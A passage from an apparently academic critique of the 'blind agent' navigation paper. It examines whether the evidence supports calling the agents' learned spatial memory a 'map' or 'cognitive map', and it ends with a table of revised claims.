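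The floor plans decoded from the blind agent's memory don't show that the agent uses the information in them, because the researchers trained the decoder and the agent never sees its output. In the memory transplant, a second agent reads the first agent's memory without the researchers' help and walks a better path. But the second agent learned to read that memory in training, so its success doesn't show that the first agent reads the same information.

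The first agent differs from the wall because its actions depend on its memory, as the tests with a shortened memory showed. But the experiments don't identify which contents of the memory the policy uses to choose a route.

The endless series of readers is less of a threat in artificial networks, where the policy is the reader and researchers can inspect every calculation it makes. In the Sokoban agents, they have described how learned connections extend a plan one square at a time, and no step in this process requires a reader who already knows how to plan. This is the sort of account that Guest and Martin ask for. Unlike Bennett, they don't want researchers to abandon the term "cognitive map", but they want anyone who keeps it to say which of these uses is meant:

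- **A phenomenon.** The animal looks as if it were reading a map.
- **A capacity.** The term is another name for an ability, such as navigation.
- **A functional role.** Computing maps is what a certain brain region is for.
- **A kind of representation.** The brain holds information with map-like content, such as the relations between landmarks.
- **A theory.** The term stands for a full account of how the representation works.

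Each use on the list requires more than the one before it. The first requires almost nothing, because "anything can look like anything". The last requires researchers to describe both the internal states that do the computing and what those states are about.

The title of the blind-agent paper fits the fourth use, but the paper's claim to explain the success of map-free agents needs more, because it is about how the agents navigate. Wijmans and colleagues could reply that a visitor's street plan can explain how she crossed a strange city, even if we don't describe how the plan was printed. This is a fair answer about how the map is stored, which is the subject of their disclaimer. But the plan explains her success only if she consulted it, so the explanation of the agents' success still depends on the claim that they use their maps.

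### The case for the paper's wording

Tolman and Gallistel had established the broad use of "map" long before Wijmans and colleagues used it. The team didn't ignore the ambiguity either. TWIML AI's *Building Maps and Spatial Awareness in Blind AI Agents with Dhruv Batra* (2023), a podcast interview with a co-author of the paper, covered the different meanings of "maps" in AI and cognitive science, according to the episode summary.

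Writers may use a common word in an unusually broad or narrow sense if they define it. This defence covers the title and most uses of "map-like" in the paper, but not sentences that rely on another sense, such as those about cognitive maps in animals. It is also weaker for readers who see only the title and abstract, because neither includes the definition.

The term "existence proof" provides a better defence. The researchers wanted to show that mapping can emerge in a network that wasn't designed for it, and a single example is enough for that. They don't need to know the mechanism, just as a chemist can show that a compound forms under certain conditions without knowing the reaction's steps, as long as she can identify the compound. The second agent's shorter paths identify the map by the footnote's definition but not by O'Keefe and Nadel's, which leaves the existence proof incomplete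 if theirs is used. A single example also can't show that maps are the usual result of learning to navigate, so this defence doesn't extend to the conjecture about a natural solution.

Another defence is that neuroscientists often infer maps from similar evidence, including correlations between brain activity and location, so it would be unfair to accept the inference in rats but call it overclaiming in LSTMs. But Guest and Martin object to this inference in neuroscience too, as do Ritchie and colleagues in their criticism of decoding. The blind-agent paper follows common practice, but that practice may be unsound. Neuroscientists also have some evidence of a kind that the blind-agent study lacks, such as the finding that disrupting grid cells impairs path integration in mice. Comparable experiments are far easier on a network, because researchers can change any value in the network and repeat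 exactly the same trip, so it is reasonable to expect more of them.

The paper's reception supports its experiments more than its vocabulary. The International Conference on Learning Representations selected it for a talk in its "top 5% paper" category and gave it one of four outstanding paper awards. The award committee began with 67 candidates, and each finalist had at least three independent evaluations. Wang (2023), in *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, calls the study "a rigorous investigation" of learned representations and of how they "may enable effective navigation". Apart from the paper's title, the citation describes the work accurately and favourably without the word "map", much as McDermott recommended.

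### Which sentences survive

The table compares the main claims with the evidence and suggests wording that the evidence would support. The first six claims come from the blind-agent paper and the last from Li and Liu.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Maps emerge in the memories of blind agents | Yes, by the footnote's definition | Blind agents learn to store spatial information that another agent can use |
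| The memory enables a second agent to take shortcuts | Yes | No change needed |
| Blind agents build "detailed maps of their environment" | No, since the decoded plans overlap with the true ones by only 32.5% on average | A decoder can recover a rough floor plan of the area around the agent's path |
| There is evidence that blind agents build cognitive maps | Only in a broad sense, such as Tolman's strip map | Blind agents store enough about a route to improve a second trip in either direction |
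| Learned maps explain the success of map-free agents | Not for agents with cameras | Learned spatial memory may help to explain how blind agents navigate |
| Cognitive maps may be a natural solution to navigation | Only as a conjecture | Some networks learn useful spatial memory when they have no easier way to navigate |
| Interaction is sufficient for embodied world models to emerge | No | A maze agent's memory holds information that helps it repeat a successful route |
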